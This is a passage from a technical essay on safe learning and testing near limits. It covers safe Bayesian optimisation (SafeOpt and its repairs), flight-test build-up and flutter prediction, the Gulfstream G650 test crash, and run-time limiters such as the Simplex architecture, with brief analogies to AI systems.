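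The 2016 paper also separated safety from performance. A controller can track its target closely and still require more than the motors can deliver, so the new version models each safety constraint as its own function and counts an option as safe only if the lower bound for every constraint meets its threshold. It also handles "contexts", conditions that the engineers do not choose, and uses evidence from one context in another if the kernel treats them as related. The researchers used this to tune a drone for different flying speeds. The guarantee holds only if every context that arises has at least one option already certified as safe. If a context has none, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest stopping and asking an expert.

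### Expanding only where it is useful

SafeOpt mixes trials that enlarge the safe set with trials that look for the best option inside it. A later algorithm, StageOpt, first expands the safe set and then optimises within it, according to the survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021). StageOpt suits a team that needs to know the limits anyway, since it maps them before using trials to improve performance.

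Both algorithms can waste trials. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that SafeOpt expands the safe set in every direction, including those already known to score poorly. The paper proposes expanding only towards options that could still be the best. In goal-oriented safe exploration, which Matteo Turchetta, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause proposed in 2019, a separate algorithm designed without regard to safety suggests an option. If the option is already certified, the system tries it. Otherwise, the system runs safe trials chosen to settle whether that option is safe. Similarly, an airline that wants to raise its agent's refund limit needs evidence about larger refunds. Mapping every other edge of the envelope would delay the step without making it any safer.

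Unlike these methods, GoSafe, which Dominik Baumann and colleagues introduced in 2021, can cross an unsafe gap because it monitors each trial as it runs. It may try a controller setting far from the certified ones, starting the robot in a state from which a backup controller can recover it. If the robot comes close to leaving the states that the backup can handle, the backup takes over. If the trial finishes without the backup, the new setting becomes a seed from which the safe set can grow on the far side of the gap. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have used GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, an inverted pendulum mounted on a rotating arm. The method works only if harm develops slowly enough for someone or something to interrupt it. A doctor could not use it to avoid a painful stimulation,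 because the patient would feel the pain at once.

### Systems that move from one state to another

SafeOpt treats each trial as separate. But many systems pass through a series of states, and a harmless state can lead to a harmful one. A pendulum balancing upright that leans 20 degrees will fall unless its motor is strong enough to bring it back. For these systems, engineers try to find the region of attraction, the set of states from which the controller brings the system back to its target.

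Engineers can certify a region using a Lyapunov function, V(s), which assigns each state s an energy-like value that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step from every state where V(s) ≤ c, then a system that starts in that set stays there and ends up at the target. Engineers can then enlarge the certified region by raising c, as long as the condition still holds throughout.

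When engineers do not know exactly how the system moves, they can model its motion with a Gaussian process and require V to fall even in the worst case the model allows. Suppose the state is a single number and V(s) = s². At s = 2, the model predicts that the next state will be between 0.8 and 1.6. V would fall from 4 to at most 2.56, so the state passes. At s = 3, the prediction is between 0.9 and 3.3. V might rise from 9 to 10.89, so the state fails, even though the controller may handle it well. The engineers collect more data around s = 2, and the prediction at s = 3 narrows to between 1.6 and 2.6. V would now fall from 9 to at most 6.76, so they can add s = 3 to the region, provided that every state with a smaller V passes too.

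*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) tested this approach on a simulated pendulum half a metre long with a mass of 150 grams. The initial safe set contained leans of up to 5 degrees and speeds of up to 10 degrees per second. The researchers deliberately gave the algorithm a model with the wrong mass and friction. On its own, this model implied a region of attraction that included states from which the pendulum would fall. The algorithm learned the model's error from experiments inside the certified region, and its estimate of the region of attraction included none of those states.

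That version kept the controller fixed. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp and colleagues let the algorithm improve the controller as well. They again used an inverted pendulum, this time with a neural network as the controller. The algorithm trains the network on the current model, computes the region of attraction for the new controller, and collects more data only inside that region. If an update makes the region smaller, the engineers can go back to the previous certified controller. At the end of the experiment, the estimated region lay inside the true one.

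To make the method practical, the researchers gave up the proof that it eventually explores everything it safely could, but kept the proof of safety. They also had to check the condition on V over a grid of states. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a pendulum has only two, its angle and speed.

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) adapts SafeOpt's idea of expanders. Its algorithm looks for informative points near the edge of the safe set, but only among those that the system can both reach and return from.

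### How common implementations void the guarantee

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues argue in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that SafeOpt's guarantee has not applied to the software people run. As far as they know, every implementation until then had replaced the theorem's β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4, which the proof does not cover. Users also can't find a good constant by trial and error, because the errors would be the accidents the algorithm is supposed to prevent.

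To measure how much this matters, they generated 100 random functions that satisfied the theory's assumptions and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2 and the correct kernel, the true function went outside the model's bounds somewhere in 27 per cent of the data sets on average. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs included an unsafe trial.

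They proposed two main repairs. The first, Real-β-SafeOpt, keeps the original algorithm but computes β from a tighter formula:

β = B + (R/√λ) × √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ) / δ))

Here R describes the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance the model assumes, K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of points tried so far, I is the identity matrix, and det is the determinant. Unlike the 2015 formula, this one gives numbers small enough to use. But it still requires B, the upper bound on the RKHS norm, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive B from realistic knowledge of a practical problem.

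The second repair, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. After observing y at x, it admits x' if

y − E − L × d(x, x') ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The proof is short. The true score at x is at least y − E, and between x and x' it can fall by at most L × d(x, x'), so the score at x' is at least h. If L and E are correct, this holds with certainty, whatever the kernel or β. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe option to try, but a bad model can now only waste trials. In exchange, LoSBO has no proof that it will explore everything it safely could.

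The table shows the results for all the versions. The true norm was 10, and Fiedler and colleagues also ran the first repair with B set too low and too high. Final performance is how far the chosen option got from the safety threshold towards the best possible score.

| Version | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Same, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
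| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With the correct B, the first repair was safe but failed to start in almost a third of runs. Setting B too low led to unsafe trials again, and setting it too high stopped most runs from starting. A team that does not know B therefore has no value to choose that is obviously both safe and useful.

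LoSBO did best on every measure, but the test favoured it. The researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10 per cent, which nobody can do for a function they have not yet explored. If L is too small, LoSBO fails in the same way as the example in which the true slope was 4. Estimating L from trials doesn't solve the problem because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, those trials would already have to be safe.

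The disagreement is about which assumption an engineer can defend. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped L in part because they found a kernel more intuitive to specify. Fiedler and colleagues prefer L because it has a plain meaning, the fastest rate at which the score can change, and engineers often know something about that rate. Fiedler and colleagues seem to have the better argument for safety, because a kernel may be easy to choose but does not provide the value of B that the guarantee needs. Stenger and colleagues suggest estimating L with a sensitivity analysis or a simulation, though they warn that this is not trivial. The expansion would then rest on the same kinds of evidence as the seed region, with the same weaknesses.

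Stenger and colleagues found that most applications still set β to a constant. They say this often invalidates the guarantee but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. They cite one project that reported safety violations caused by incorrect kernel settings, and another that used the Lipschitz approach to tune a car's steering control.

### Accepting a fixed rate of violations

Another approach to the problem is to assume nothing about f. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) proposes SAFE-BOCP, an algorithm that lets the user choose a tolerable rate of unsafe trials and meets it whatever the safety function looks like. Roughly, online conformal prediction makes the algorithm more cautious after an unsafe trial and gradually less cautious after safe ones, so that the long-run rate of violations settles at or below the target.

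The rate can be small but not zero. With a target of 5 per cent, a run of 100 trials might include about five unsafe ones, and the guarantee does not cover any particular trial. This could be acceptable for film recommendations, where a violation means a disappointing evening, but not for an aircraft, where a single violation may cause a crash. The method is therefore best suited to steps where failures do little harm, can be reversed and are noticed quickly, since the algorithm can't correct for violations that nobody reports.

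### Wrong models and many variables

Work in 2025 and 2026 has weakened some of SafeOpt's assumptions, but not the ones that cause the most trouble. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) handles any kind of noise that engineers can simulate, but still assumes that they know the RKHS norm. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) estimates the norm from samples of the function. If nobody has yet operated the system outside its seed region, though, those samples would have to come from somewhere safe, and they might miss a sharp drop further out. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) derives its bounds differently and proves that each trial is safe with high probability, but it also starts from a set of options that the user already knows are safe.

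*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) covers the case where f is outside the kernel's collection of functions but within some distance ε of a function in it. Its algorithm widens the upper bound to allow for the mismatch. The paper proves a limit on regret, the total score lost by not always choosing the best option. That is useful for optimising a website, but an algorithm can have low regret and still run a few disastrous trials, so the limit does not replace a safety guarantee.

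A model can also become wrong because the system changes. SafeOpt assumes that f stays the same, but motors wear and batteries age. Stenger and colleagues describe two responses. One builds an assumption about the rate of change into the Gaussian process, so that old measurements count for less. The other deletes old data, either on a rolling basis or when the system's behaviour no longer matches the model, and researchers have used a version of this on a quadcopter. With either response, the safe set must be able to shrink, and the algorithm needs a fallback that remains safe.

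SafeOpt also becomes harder to run as the number of variables grows. It works through a finite list of options, so engineers usually divide each variable into a grid. With 100 values per variable, the drone's two gains gave 10,000 combinations, and six variables would give a trillion. Fiedler and colleagues describe this kind of algorithm as impractical beyond about three variables. They offer a variant of LoSBO that needs no grid, because its safe set is a collection of balls, one around each point already tried, with a radius of (y − E − h) / L. They tested it on functions of up to ten variables.

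*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) builds its model from a sum of simpler functions and replaces the computationally demanding search for expanders with an approximate search near the boundary of the safe set. Its guarantee still depends on a well-chosen kernel. An additive model could also miss a hazard that arises only from a combination of variables, such as heavy rain on a fast road, if none of its simpler functions includes those variables together.

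*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) goes further by admitting an option if its upper bound clears the threshold. Because an option no longer needs strong evidence before a trial, the algorithm can explore several separate safe regions. But the proof holds only when the required probability that each trial is safe is below 50 per cent. For anything stricter, the algorithm goes back to the lower bound. Using the upper bound may be sensible for tuning a robot in a laboratory where failures do little harm, but it gives up the high confidence in safety that is the main reason for using SafeOpt.

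All the methods that extend safety from one option to its neighbours need a meaningful distance between options, even when there are few variables. If conversations and software tasks have no such distance, nobody can justify a value of L for a language model.

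## Approaching a limit in flight tests

Flight testers can use airspeed to measure the distance between test conditions, a kind of measure that language models seem to lack. But testers often have no trustworthy value for L, the limit on how fast safety can fall as speed changes. An aircraft can behave almost identically over a wide range of speeds and then become dangerous with a small further change in speed. Testers therefore use the build-up approach, moving to the next test point only once they understand the result of the last one.

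### The build-up procedure

The NTSB's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, quotes a definition from the US Naval Test Pilot School. Testers begin with the "best documented, least hazardous data points" and work towards the ones they eventually want. In practice, the team repeats a short procedure:

1. Engineers predict what the instruments will read at the next point, such as the load on a wing or how quickly a vibration dies away.
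2. They agree on the readings at which the crew will abandon the test, and on what the crew will do then.
3. The crew flies the point and holds the aircraft steady for long enough to record good data.
4. Engineers compare the measurements with the prediction.
5. If the two match and leave enough margin, the team proceeds. If the data are too poor to tell, it repeats the point. If they disagree, it stops until someone has explained why.

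The rule to stop is the hardest to follow, because the aircraft has usually landed safely. The Navy manual requires a stop after any unexpected result, or after an unexpected trend across several results. Suppose engineers predict that the load on a wing will reach 40, 50 and then 60 per cent of its limit at three successive speeds, and the sensors read 41, 55 and 72. The wing is still well within its limit, but the error has grown from 1 percentage point to 5 to 12. If the same model predicts 70 per cent at the next speed, the engineers have no good reason to trust it.

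*Aeroelastic certification with EASA* (Garcia, 2026) reports that testers of light aircraft in Europe now increase speed by 5 to 10 km/h at a time when close to the never-exceed speed, the highest speed at which a pilot may fly. They take new measurements between steps. Such short steps change the readings only slightly. If the change is smaller than the measurement error, two neighbouring points cannot show whether the aircraft is getting closer to danger, and the team needs more points or better data.

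Garcia, a structures expert at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), calls flight testing the "last safety net". Engineers should already have found the dangerous speeds by analysis and by shaking the aircraft on the ground.

### Monitoring and abort criteria

During a test, the aircraft usually sends its measurements by radio to engineers on the ground. The engineers can watch quantities that the pilots have no time to watch or cannot see, and tell the crew to stop. This works only if the danger develops slowly enough for people to notice it, report it and respond.

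The team should set its abort criteria well short of the predicted limit. Suppose engineers predict that a wing will stall (the air will separate from it and it will lose lift) at an angle of 13 degrees to the oncoming air. The prediction could be wrong by 1.5 degrees, the angle rises by 2 degrees per second during the manoeuvre, and the crew needs one second to react. The highest sensible abort threshold is then 13 − 1.5 − 2 × 1, or 9.5 degrees. A threshold of 12.5 degrees would be too high, because the wing could stall at 11.5.

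A threshold is also useless if nobody is watching for it. The team has to specify which part of the test the threshold applies to, who is monitoring it and what the crew should do when it is reached. It should decide this before the flight, because a crew in the middle of a test wants to finish it. The response also has to be safe at that point in the flight. A pilot at high altitude can often slow down, but one who has just taken off has little room to lower the nose.

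### The margin beyond the operating limit

Testers can get an airliner approved without flying it to a dangerous speed. *Aeroelastic stability requirements*, section 25.629 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires designers to make the aircraft free of flutter and related instabilities at every combination of speed and altitude up to the design dive speed, plus a 15 per cent speed margin.

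The rule measures this in equivalent airspeed, which is the speed at sea level that would put the same air pressure on the aircraft. An aircraft with a design dive speed of 300 knots must be free of flutter up to 345 knots. Because air pressure rises with the square of speed, a 15 per cent margin in speed allows for about 32 per cent more pressure.

Pilots test an aircraft only up to its demonstrated dive speed. The evidence for higher speeds comes from analysis, wind tunnels and vibration tests on the ground. Engineers therefore believe that a region beyond the one pilots have flown is also safe.

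That belief depends on extrapolation, so the rule also covers how the aircraft behaves on the way to the tested limit. Its vibrations must die away quickly enough at every speed, and this damping must show no "large and rapid reduction" near the limit. The FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024) advises testers to look for a clear trend of damping against speed and, if they cannot find one, to fly enough test points to be confident there is no adverse trend.

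The FAA does not set a minimum level of damping for flight tests, but it describes thresholds for the analysis. In one common method, engineers calculate how much damping the structure would have to supply to keep each important vibration stable. The structure should not need to supply any damping below the dive speed, and should need a value of no more than 0.03 below 1.15 times the dive speed. The method assumes that a real structure has this much damping.

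The 15 per cent margin is a convention that regulators have changed. US rules in the 1940s used 20 per cent, based on Army research. According to Garcia, Europe lowered its margin for large aircraft from 20 to 15 per cent in 2005 and still uses 20 per cent for light aircraft.

### Why engineers track damping against airspeed

A wing in flight can bend up and down and twist. Twisting changes the angle at which the wing meets the air, and so changes its lift. At low speeds, the air drains energy from these movements. At higher speeds, bending and twisting can synchronize so that the extra lift from twisting pushes the wing up while it is already moving up. The air then adds energy to the vibration on every cycle. Flutter begins when the air supplies more energy than the structure can dissipate.

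Engineers describe how fast a vibration dies away by its damping ratio, ζ. If the ratio is small, each cycle multiplies the size of the vibration by about

e^(−2πζ)

With a damping ratio (ζ) of 1.5 per cent, the vibration shrinks by about 9 per cent per cycle. At zero, it stays the same size. At −1.5 per cent, it grows by about 10 per cent per cycle, so in a wing that vibrates 16 times a second it doubles in less than half a second. The crew would have almost no time to respond, so testers need a measurement that worsens before flutter starts.

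A smooth flight is poor evidence of safety, because a wing close to its flutter speed may hardly move until something disturbs it. Testers therefore disturb it on purpose, for example by knocking the control stick or using shakers, and measure the damping, or how quickly the movement fades. Garcia argues that it is safer to excite the vibrations enough to measure them. Testers can also use natural turbulence, though she says that measuring damping precisely this way takes several minutes of recording.

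If damping falls steadily as speed rises, engineers can extend the trend to estimate the speed at which damping would reach zero. AI developers would need a comparable measurement to approach a limit this way. A count of failures is a poor substitute because it stays at zero until the system starts to fail.

### The Aerostructures Test Wing

Flight tests rarely show how accurate flutter predictions are, because testers stop before they reach flutter. So NASA built a wing that it was willing to lose. *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (Lind, 2003) reports the results.

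The Aerostructures Test Wing was 18 inches long and weighed 2.66 pounds. Engineers built it from fibreglass, foam and carbon fibre, with no metal, and mounted it on a fixture under an F-15 fighter. They designed it to flutter at a speed at which the F-15 could fly safely. Patches of piezoelectric material, which changes shape under a voltage, shook the wing, and 18 strain gauges and three accelerometers measured its response.

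At each test point, the pilot held speed and altitude steady. The instruments recorded 30 seconds of response to turbulence, then 60 seconds while the patches swept from 5 to 35 vibrations a second. The pilot then accelerated to the next point. NASA Tech Briefs (2003) adds that the data went to a control room, where engineers ran them through the flutter-prediction methods.

In its final form, the wing flew four times and covered 21 test points at Mach 0.50 to 0.83 and altitudes of 10,000 to 20,000 feet. On the last flight, flutter destroyed the wing at Mach 0.83 and 10,000 feet (about 460 knots equivalent airspeed).

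The 21 test points yielded only 15 usable estimates of damping. At the others, the bending vibration was too weak for engineers to measure. The problem was worst between Mach 0.50 and 0.70, the slow, relatively safe speeds from which a team would most like to extrapolate.

The good measurements also gave little early warning. Damping showed no trend towards instability until the wing approached 350 knots, about three-quarters of the speed at which it broke up. Engineers expect the frequencies of bending and twisting to converge before this kind of flutter, but they did not appear to converge until the wing was very close to breaking up. A team that estimated L from the slower flights would have concluded that damping barely changed with speed and set L much too low.

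For an aircraft that flutters at 460 knots, the 15 per cent rule would allow a dive speed of at most 400 knots. If its damping behaved like the test wing's, the downward trend would appear only in the last 50 knots of the flight tests. The advice to look for a clear trend is sensible, but most of the test points might not show one.

### Five ways to predict flutter

Lind used the flights to compare five methods of predicting the flutter speed. Four of them rely on flight data alone:

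- The damping fit draws a quadratic curve through the measured damping and finds the speed at which it reaches zero.
- The envelope function looks at how the outline of a vibration shrinks after a sudden push. Engineers calculate the average time, t̄, at which the outline is concentrated and track S = 1/t̄ as speed rises. If the vibration does not fade at all, t̄ is half the length of the recording, t_max, so flutter begins when S = 2/t_max.
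- The Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin combines the frequencies and damping of two vibrations into one number, which is positive when the wing is stable. Engineers fit a quadratic curve to that number against air pressure and see where it reaches zero.
- The ARMA method (autoregressive moving average) fits a statistical model to the wing's response to turbulence, calculates a similar stability number from it, and extrapolates that.

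A quadratic curve has three unknown coefficients, so engineers need at least three good measurements to fit one. Even then, small errors matter when the damping barely changes with speed. If the damping measures 3.0, 3.1 and 3.0 per cent at 250, 300 and 350 knots, the fitted curve reaches zero damping at about 578 knots. If an error of 0.2 percentage points raises the last reading to 3.2, the points form a rising line that reaches zero only at a negative speed, so the fit gives no usable prediction.

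The fifth method, the flutterometer, starts with a theoretical model of the wing. Where the measured response differs from the model's, engineers add enough uncertainty to the model to cover the difference. The model then describes a range of possible wings, and the method calculates the speed up to which all of them would stay stable. *Flight Testing with the Flutterometer* (Lind, 2003) describes how engineers can run the method during a test and update the margin at successive test points.

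In one comparison, Lind gave each method only the data from a single Mach number. The table shows three of the six results, in feet per second. A dash means the method produced a negative or imaginary speed.

| Method | Mach 0.55 | Mach 0.65 | Mach 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damping fit | 664 | – | 882 |
| Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin | – | – | 870 |
| Envelope function | 732 | – | 884 |
| ARMA | 591 | 2,867 | 886 |
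| Flutterometer | 652 | 741 | 852 |
| "True" flutter speed | 660 | 749 | 871 |

At Mach 0.65, three of the data-only methods produced no prediction, and the fourth predicted almost four times the reference speed. At Mach 0.55, the damping fit came within 1 per cent, but the envelope function was 11 per cent too high. An engineer who did not know the right answer would have had no reason to trust the damping fit over the others.

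At Mach 0.80, all four data-only methods predicted flutter to within 2 per cent, but three of the predictions were slightly too high. A crew that treated any of those three as a safe limit would have encountered flutter before reaching it.

The flutterometer's predictions were 8 to 19 feet per second below the reference speeds at all six Mach numbers. The wing fluttered only near Mach 0.8, and the prediction for Mach 0.80 was about 2 per cent too low. Lind derived the other reference speeds from the model's characteristics and from assumptions about how the wing would behave. The flutterometer also uses a model of the wing, so its close agreement at low speeds is weak evidence that it was right about the real wing.

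Lind also predicted the flutter speed at 10,000 feet after each test point, using all the data so far from every Mach number. This breaks some of the methods' assumptions, but testers may work this way in practice. With data from below 350 knots, the four data-only predictions were scattered and sometimes invalid. As Lind added data from faster points, they converged on the true speed of 460 knots. The flutterometer's prediction fell slightly after the first test point and then remained constant, below the true speed. It did not converge because this version never corrected its underlying model, even when the later data could have improved it.

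A steady prediction can also be misleading. At test points where the bending vibration hardly responded, the data contained no information about that vibration, so the flutterometer kept its existing uncertainty level. An engineer who saw an unchanged margin might think the new flight had confirmed the old estimate when it had added no evidence.

Lind recommends that testers start with the flutterometer, which gives a cautious estimate from the low-speed test points, and use it until they approach the speed it predicts. They should then rely more heavily on the data-only methods to find the exact flutter speed, while still proceeding with "extreme caution".

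The first half of this advice is easier to accept than the second. Going beyond the cautious estimate means accepting more risk to get a more accurate answer, which made sense for a small wing that NASA had built to break. If a crewed aircraft doesn't need the extra speed, the team may do well to stop at the cautious estimate. If it does, the team should rely more on agreement among several methods than on the most optimistic one.

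The evidence is also limited to one small wing that fluttered once. Lind notes that the wing's predicted flutter speed was very sensitive to small changes in its mass distribution, so the model might have been less accurate on another wing. Dimitriadis and Cooper (2001), in *Flutter Prediction from Flight Flutter Test Data*, had earlier compared methods on simulated tests and found that simple approaches such as the damping fit and the envelope function were the most reliable for larger systems. That supports using simple methods when the data are good, but leaves open what to do when the data are poor.

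### The Gulfstream G650 crash

On 2 April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a test takeoff in Roswell, New Mexico, killing two pilots and two flight test engineers. The crew had pulled the right engine back to idle to simulate an engine failure. As the aircraft left the ground, its right wing stalled and dropped until the tip hit the runway. The aircraft slid off the runway, struck a concrete structure and caught fire.

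According to Gulfstream's predictions, the aircraft should not have stalled at that point. The key quantity was the angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft's long axis and the oncoming air. The NTSB gives the following figures for the accident flight.

| | Angle of attack |
|---|---|
| Predicted stall, away from the ground | 14.7° |
| Predicted stall, near the ground | 13.1° |
| Stall warning | 12.3° |
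| Actual stall | 11.2° |

A wing stalls at a smaller angle near the ground than higher up. Gulfstream originally allowed 2 degrees for this difference, based on wind-tunnel tests and earlier aircraft. In March 2011, the engineer leading the takeoff tests reduced the allowance to 1.6 degrees after misinterpreting flight data. The actual difference was about 3.5 degrees.

The warning device, which shakes the pilot's controls, had also been going off during tests and spoiling the results. Engineers raised its setting from 11.6 to 12.3 degrees, which nearly halved the margin they thought they had. The wing stalled below the old setting too, so keeping it would not have warned the pilots before the stall. On the accident flight, the controls first shook 1.7 seconds after the stall. Gulfstream had disabled the automatic limiter intended for the finished aircraft because its software was not ready.

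#### Two earlier warnings

The same wing had stalled twice before. On 16 November 2010, during flight 88, the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right just after takeoff, and the crew recovered. The largest recorded angle of attack was about 11.5 degrees, below the 12.2 degrees at which Gulfstream expected a stall in that configuration. The team decided that the pilot had raised the nose too far and repeated the test straight away.

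On 14 March 2011, during flight 132, the aircraft again rolled 8 degrees to the right. This time, the pilots said in the cockpit that it had stalled. The lead engineer was also worried about a stall, but he and the senior test pilot later rejected that explanation because the angle of attack had stayed 1.5 degrees below the predicted stall angle. They blamed a sideways motion of the aircraft, made worse because the system that damps it was switched off. The NTSB later found that the wing had stalled at 11 degrees.

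The team rejected a stall as the cause of the roll because the aircraft was below its predicted stall angle. Under the build-up procedure, when an aircraft rolls by itself below that angle, the team should treat the roll as evidence that the prediction may be wrong and check the prediction before using it to rule out a stall.

After the event, they suspended this type of takeoff until the damping system was working again, which would have been a reasonable precaution if their explanation had been right. But nobody confirmed the explanation before the tests resumed on the day of the accident. The NTSB concluded that the data from the two earlier flights were enough to work out the real stall angle. A rule requiring senior engineers to analyse any unexpected roll before the next high-risk flight would probably have stopped the programme in November, and again in March.

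Gulfstream had done that kind of analysis after similar rolls on two earlier aircraft. One aircraft hit the runway with its wingtip, and the other landed hard. Both rolls happened during official certification flights, in which the FAA took part. The G650's two rolls happened in company tests and caused no damage, so they received less attention, although Gulfstream could have learned what it needed from them.

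#### Trying to reach an impossible speed

The team also had not explained why its takeoffs were too fast. The team wanted the aircraft to reach a height of 35 feet at a low target speed because a lower speed meant a shorter takeoff, and Gulfstream had promised customers that the G650 could take off from a 6,000-foot runway. The test plan allowed an error of 2 knots either way, but on the day of the accident all 11 completed takeoffs were too fast by 4 to 12 knots.

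The targets were wrong. Gulfstream had set them at the lowest speed the regulations allowed, worked backwards using figures from an older aircraft, and never checked them in a simulation. But during the tests, the team treated the excess speed as a problem with how the pilots were flying, and tried to fix it by raising the nose sooner and pausing for less time on the way up. After the crash, Gulfstream raised the target for the accident conditions from 135 to 150 knots.

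The tests changed in small steps, somewhat like a careful build-up, but this did not protect the crew because nobody was using the results to check how close the aircraft was to stalling. On one takeoff that morning, the nose rose to 11 degrees half a second after liftoff and stayed there for about a second before rising again. The angle of attack peaked at 10.3 degrees, less than a degree below the angle at which the aircraft later stalled. On the accident takeoff, the pilot made almost the same control movements, but the nose was about 1 degree higher at liftoff.

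At a briefing the day before, the lead engineer had told the team to abort if the nose reached 11 degrees early in the takeoff. He did not say when the limit stopped applying, although the nose had to rise further once the aircraft was climbing. The limit was not on the test cards, the pilots and engineers understood it differently, and no one on the ground was assigned to monitor it. An engineer in the telemetry trailer reported that the nose was a little high on the earlier takeoff, but the pilot explained that this was part of the technique.

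Even following the limit perfectly would probably not have saved the aircraft. On the final takeoff, the pitch angle and the angle of attack both passed 11 degrees only about a tenth of a second before the wing stalled. Both had risen by about 1 degree in the previous 0.4 seconds, so a crew that took one second to react would have needed a limit of roughly 8.7 degrees, which is below the 9 degrees the pilots were aiming for. The pilots needed a higher takeoff speed, which would have let the wing lift the aircraft at a smaller angle, because watching more closely could not have made the manoeuvre safe.

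#### The schedule

Gulfstream had until 28 September 2011 to certify the G650 under its original application. After that, the aircraft would have to meet any safety rules that had come into force in the meantime. Development was late, and on 31 March, two days before the crash, the FAA wrote to the company about its "overly aggressive schedule". A Gulfstream director later told investigators that managers had avoided extending the schedule because people would then work less urgently.

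The schedule also affected the order of the work. The lead engineer planned the tests, ran them and wrote up the results. He had finished a draft report on the earlier takeoff data only about a week before the crash, and the group that calculated the target speeds did not review it until a month afterwards. Gulfstream did not formally require a manager to confirm that this analysis was complete before the next takeoffs began.

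Gulfstream accepted full responsibility for the accident but denied that schedule pressure had contributed to it, though it conceded that an ambitious schedule might have made people reluctant to challenge assumptions. The evidence better supports the NTSB's view that the pressure probably contributed because the company had no strong process to resist it. AINonline's *NTSB* (2012) quotes the board's chairman, Deborah Hersman, as saying that deadlines motivate people but "safety must always trump schedule". The schedule does not explain everything, however, since the earlier rolls may also have seemed minor because they caused no damage.

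Gulfstream did not resume this part of the programme until December 2011. It began running simulations at the test site so that engineers could compare the aircraft's behaviour with predictions during the tests, and committed to stopping the tests whenever they could not explain a difference. It also changed the stall warning to account for height above the ground. The FAA certified the G650 on 7 September 2012. Gulfstream changed the takeoff technique and increased the engines' maximum takeoff thrust by 5 per cent to keep its promise of a 6,000-foot takeoff at the new, higher speeds.

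## Limiters that let an unproven controller be tested

The G650 crashed with its automatic limiter switched off. A *limiter* is a separate mechanism that overrides a human or automatic controller when the system nears a set limit. The system then switches to a *fallback*, which can be a simpler controller, a person or a safe state such as standing still. If the limiter and fallback are reliable, engineers can test a controller they do not yet trust, because its bad commands should not take the system outside the verified region.

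One common limiter is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that it was originally meant for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. The unproven controller normally runs the system while a monitor checks whether it is safe to let it continue. If it isn't, a simple, verified controller takes over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two controllers do not need the same abilities. For example, a fighter jet's fallback controller does not need to be able to dogfight, as long as it can return the jet to safe flight.

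*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that verifying a limiter does not get harder as the main controller gets more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the controller. This is a big advantage with learned controllers, because retraining one undermines the old evidence about it but not the evidence about the limiter, as long as the aircraft and the limits stay the same.

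### Acting early enough

A limiter has to act while the fallback can still recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and driving toward it at 100 mph. The car has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it can no longer avoid the crash. They therefore distinguish the states that the rules allow from the smaller set of safe states, from which the fallback can keep the system within the rules indefinitely.

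For a car whose fallback is to brake, the boundary of the safe set is the stopping distance:

d = vt + v² / 2a

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 15 + 75 = 90 metres to stop, so a limiter that acts 80 metres from the wall acts too late.

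The calculation depends on an accurate figure for braking. If the road is wet and the car can decelerate at only 3 metres per second squared, a limiter set to act 90 metres from the wall will let the car hit it at about 21 metres per second (47 mph). This would happen even if the fallback worked as intended, because its designers overestimated how hard the car could brake.

Aircraft have less room for error. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force had installed less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It had been falling at more than 900 feet per second, so it would have hit the ground if the system had acted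 about three seconds later.

A limiter that acts too early also causes problems, because interrupting safe flying makes the aircraft less useful. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) lists avoiding nuisance interventions among the system's main design principles, and credits the system with saving 13 pilots. The system contains no machine learning, and the unproven controller it limits is a human pilot.

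### The X-62A

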